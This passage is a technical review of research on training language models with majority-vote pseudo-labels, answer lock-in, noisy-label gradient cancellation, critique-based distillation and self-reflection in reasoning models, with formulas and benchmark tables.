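*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons why a vote can give a wrong label for training. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may by chance produce a different winner. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of a wrong label is

$$U = B + (1-2B)V$$

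Here $B$ is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $V$ is the probability that the sampled vote returns the other answer. More samples reduce only $V$, so the label becomes more likely to be right if $B$ is 0 and more likely to be wrong if $B$ is 1.

The paper then derives an upper limit on the error of a model trained on these labels. The limit includes the share of questions on which the most common answer is wrong, and neither more votes nor more training examples reduce that share. Without outside information, the training program can't identify these questions, because a confident mistake looks the same as a confident right answer. The paper's method therefore deals only with the uncertainty from small samples, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests.

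This analysis holds the model fixed at each update. It shows that a vote can't correct its own label, but not how that label affects the model when training on other questions is changing the same weights.

### How training can lock in an early leader

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, study what happens when training returns to the same questions repeatedly. They use multiple-choice questions that the model answers with a single token, so each option has one logit. At each step, the model samples $G$ answers, and the most common one, the leader, earns the reward. In the simplest version, the update to the logit of option $a$ is proportional to

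$$\xi_a = \frac{N_a}{G}\big(\mathbb{1}\{a=\text{leader}\} - f\big)$$

where $N_a$ is the number of votes for $a$ and $f$ is the leader's share of the vote. Suppose eight samples give B four votes, D three and A one. Then $f$ is 0.5, and the updates are +0.25 for B, −0.19 for D and −0.06 for A. B is now more likely to win the next vote. If one sample had gone from B to D, D would have gained the same advantage.

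When two options start almost level, chance in the first few votes can therefore decide which one the model ends up giving almost every time. If each option's logit can change independently, the probability that the option in second place wins is approximately

$$\Pr\!\left(Z > \frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the leader's initial advantage in logits, $\eta$ is the size of the training steps, and $\bar\sigma$ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. In one simulation, the second option won 30% of the time. By this formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce that to about 15%. Smaller steps therefore favour the initial leader, which is an improvement only if the leader is right.

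In a real network, the options share weights, so lowering the probability of the other options also changes the gap between the two leaders. This can consistently favour one of them, even the one that started behind. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to predict which answer each question would settle on. They tested the predictions on three models, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, even when up to 64 questions shared the same weights.

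A question counted as decided once one answer had a probability of at least 95%. In the question sets where training continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed to another answer. The experiments did not use chains of thought, where many different texts can lead to the same answer, so the exact probabilities may not carry over to ordinary reasoning tasks.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

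Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training can succeed despite wrong labels. A training step usually combines many questions into one small update to the weights, which all questions share. At the batch sizes they tested, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from that question itself, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

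A wrong label therefore does lasting damage mainly when it pushes the weights in the same direction as other wrong labels. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, while the correct signals have a shared direction and add up. Let $R$ be the size of the misdirected part of the update relative to the update from true labels. If errors and correct signals have about the same size on each question, then

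$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $B$ is now the number of questions in the update and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong majority. The numbers $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far the errors, and the correct signals, from different questions point in the same direction. Suppose a quarter of the majorities are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is 0.20 with 256 questions and 0.05 with 4,096. If the errors are as closely related as the correct signals, it is 0.30 with 256 questions and still 0.25 with 4,096.

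To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated updates from votes and from true labels on the same sampled answers. They compared their directions with the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correction for the noise from a limited choice of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. They also changed some of the true labels on purpose. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the results were:

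| Source of rewards | Samples with a wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The value above 1 is sampling error. The length-based rule marked long correct answers as wrong and short incorrect ones as right, so its errors all favoured short answers. With enough of these errors, the update pointed away from the correct direction.

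Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once with votes and once with true labels. On the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the original model's vote was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as expected from drawing new samples alone. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

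Training on true labels still gave a better final model than training on votes, but the difference was small for a user who takes one answer and large for one who still intends to vote. On all of MATH-500, single-sample accuracy rose by 26.2 points with true labels and 23.7 with votes. The accuracy of a vote of 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with true labels, but only to 77.2% with votes.

Similar updates at each step did not lead to the same model. Doubling the number of questions per step did not close the gap, so batch size was probably not the cause. Across nine steps, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The main training comparison covers one model and only 20 steps, and Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards that have nothing to do with correctness.

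### Do these findings conflict?

The studies agree that a vote can't correct a fixed model's most common answer. They differ on how much a wrong label harms the model, but their training conditions also differed. Wilson and colleagues used 256 varied questions at each step, while Hwang and colleagues trained on small fixed sets until the model had settled on an answer to each question. Wilson and colleagues predict that errors will accumulate when training returns to the same questions, which is when lock-in appears.

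CANON falls in between. It trains on a small set of questions but makes only one pass through them, with a frozen teacher, so an answer's early lead can't grow from one vote to the next. A second round with new samples raised accuracy by at most a point, and a third lowered it.

The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that training on votes can only sharpen. A model can learn something from questions with a correct majority that corrects its answer to another question, as happened with the 13 difficult problems. TTRL returns to the same questions many times, so a model is likely to lock in some wrong answers, but it can still become more accurate overall. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL run on the 500 questions of MATH-500 in which the accuracy of the vote rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

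Shared misconceptions are the more serious danger. If a model misunderstands a rule that applies to hundreds of questions, its wrong labels may all push the weights in the same direction. Adding questions on other subjects would dilute this effect but not remove it. The experiments on mathematics provide little evidence about how common the problem is outside mathematics.

### Which kind of critique to train on

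In self-distillation, the teacher's extra context can be, for example, a reference solution or a critique of the student's attempt. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared these two with GRPO, which uses only a reward based on whether the answer is right. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the critic was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model almost 20 times larger. The critic received the reference solution, copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued from there in the student's style.

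They trained on 282 mathematics problems and tested on 30 others, with 12 samples for each:

| Feedback | One sample | Vote of 12 | At least one of 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

On single answers, training with the critique beat GRPO by 16.1 points and training with the reference solution by 5.3. The student gave these answers without any feedback in its prompt, so it had internalised part of the benefit. Voting still added 21 points to the critique-trained model's score.

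Kara and Ersoy explain the critique's advantage over reference solutions by looking at individual tokens. Suppose a student solves an equation by factoring, while the reference solution uses the quadratic formula. With the reference in its context, the teacher gives a lower probability to most of the student's wording, even where the mathematics is right. With the critique, the teacher's context contains the correct steps, so their probability rises, and the large reductions fall on the wrong step.

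The critic has to copy the student's correct steps but not the wrong ones. When it quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to repeat the error and gave it a high probability. When it said a step was correct without copying it, the teacher lowered the probability of the student's correct wording.

The exact differences are much less certain than the explanation. The 5.3-point lead over reference solutions is 19 samples out of 360. Kara and Ersoy saved the model at several stages of training and reported the best score for each measure, choosing the stage with the same 30 problems they used to report the result. By the end of training, self-distillation led GRPO by only about 8 points.

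### Learning to criticise as preparation for answering

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to write critiques and then tested whether they gave better answers. Each of the 50,000 training examples contained a question and an answer taken from online educational material, along with a critique of the answer by GPT-4o, which judged about 44% of the answers to be wrong. The models learned to reproduce the critiques. In the tests, they answered new questions without writing a draft or critique first.

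The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The third column is for models that learned to reproduce GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions:

| Model | Before training | Trained on GPT-4o's answers | Trained on GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Practice in finding errors therefore improved first answers more than practice in copying good ones did. The length of the critiques did not explain the lead, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2% with shorter ones. The lead did depend partly on the critic, as the average fell to 52.0% when GPT-4o mini wrote the critiques instead. As in Song and colleagues' experiments, the feedback came from a stronger model.

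Training a model to critique can improve its first answers without enabling it to use critiques of its own work. Models from earlier work with critique as a training objective gave better answers, but Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *Double-Checker* that these models could not make effective use of self-critique when answering questions.

### Most reflections confirm the first answer

Reasoning models seem to have internalised self-refinement, because they check their work within a single chain of thought. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, on five mathematics tests. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked every line that contained a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

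The researchers counted everything after the first such line as reflection and compared each possible answer with the next. If a chain gave 12, then 12 again, and finally 15, the first reflection confirmed the answer and the second changed it. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct answer with another. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

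These percentages make reflection look less useful than it was. A model that gets the right answer and then checks it five times adds five confirmations, even though there was nothing to correct. Reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and used 17% to 48% of the tokens.

Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a possible answer. This cut token use by 30% but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the additional reasoning had prevented about a fifth of the errors the model made when stopped early. On AIME 2025, stopping early lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. A model may also correct a calculation before it reaches any final answer, but Kang and colleagues do not count these corrections as reflection.

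To find out what models learn from reflection, the researchers trained two small models on chains that ended after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. All the chains reached the right answer, and each set contained 28 million tokens, so the set with the most reflection had about half as many questions as the set with the least. Models trained on the most reflection were still 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per answer. The longer chains may have helped because they showed several ways to solve the same problem.

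Training on examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct themselves. Across five further training sets, the share of questions with a chain that corrected a wrong answer ranged from none to all. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one showed no upward trend as that share rose, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Reinforcement learning also improved reflection very little. In two pairs of models compared before and after training, it improved first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1.

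### Training separate rounds of critique

Double-Checker moves the critique out of the chain of thought into a separate step. Xu and colleagues first asked two reasoning models to critique their own answers on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B never produced an informative critique, and its accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.7%. The 32-billion-parameter version produced one in 8.5% of cases, and its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.9%. Although these models check their work within the chain of thought, they had little ability to critique a finished solution.

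They then fine-tuned the models on 1,730 examples, which included both ordinary solutions and critiques followed by revisions. Larger models wrote the critiques after being told whether each answer was right. The trained model writes a solution with a short summary, and the program discards the long chain of thought and keeps the summary. The model criticises the summary, decides whether its answer is correct, and writes a new solution if it is not. The 7-billion-weight model could do this up to three times:

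| Test | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | Double-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.7% | 43.3% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500 | 85.6% | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 48.9% | 56.3% | 59.7% |
| GPQA | 20.7% | 24.2% | 44.4% |

Double-Checker's average lead over plain fine-tuning on the same questions was 8 points, but half of this came from GPQA. The original model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so it may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. The average lead on the four mathematics tests was 4.9 points.

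These gains don't contradict the results of Kang and colleagues, who trained models on corrections inside a longer chain of thought. Double-Checker has the model start again from a short summary and explicitly trains it to judge that summary. The scores also cover only final answers, so they don't distinguish better first attempts from successful corrections. And Double-Checker could write up to four solutions to each problem, while the plainly fine-tuned model wrote one. Comparing Double-Checker with a vote over several of that model's answers, using the same number of tokens, would better test whether the trained critiques are worth the extra tokens.
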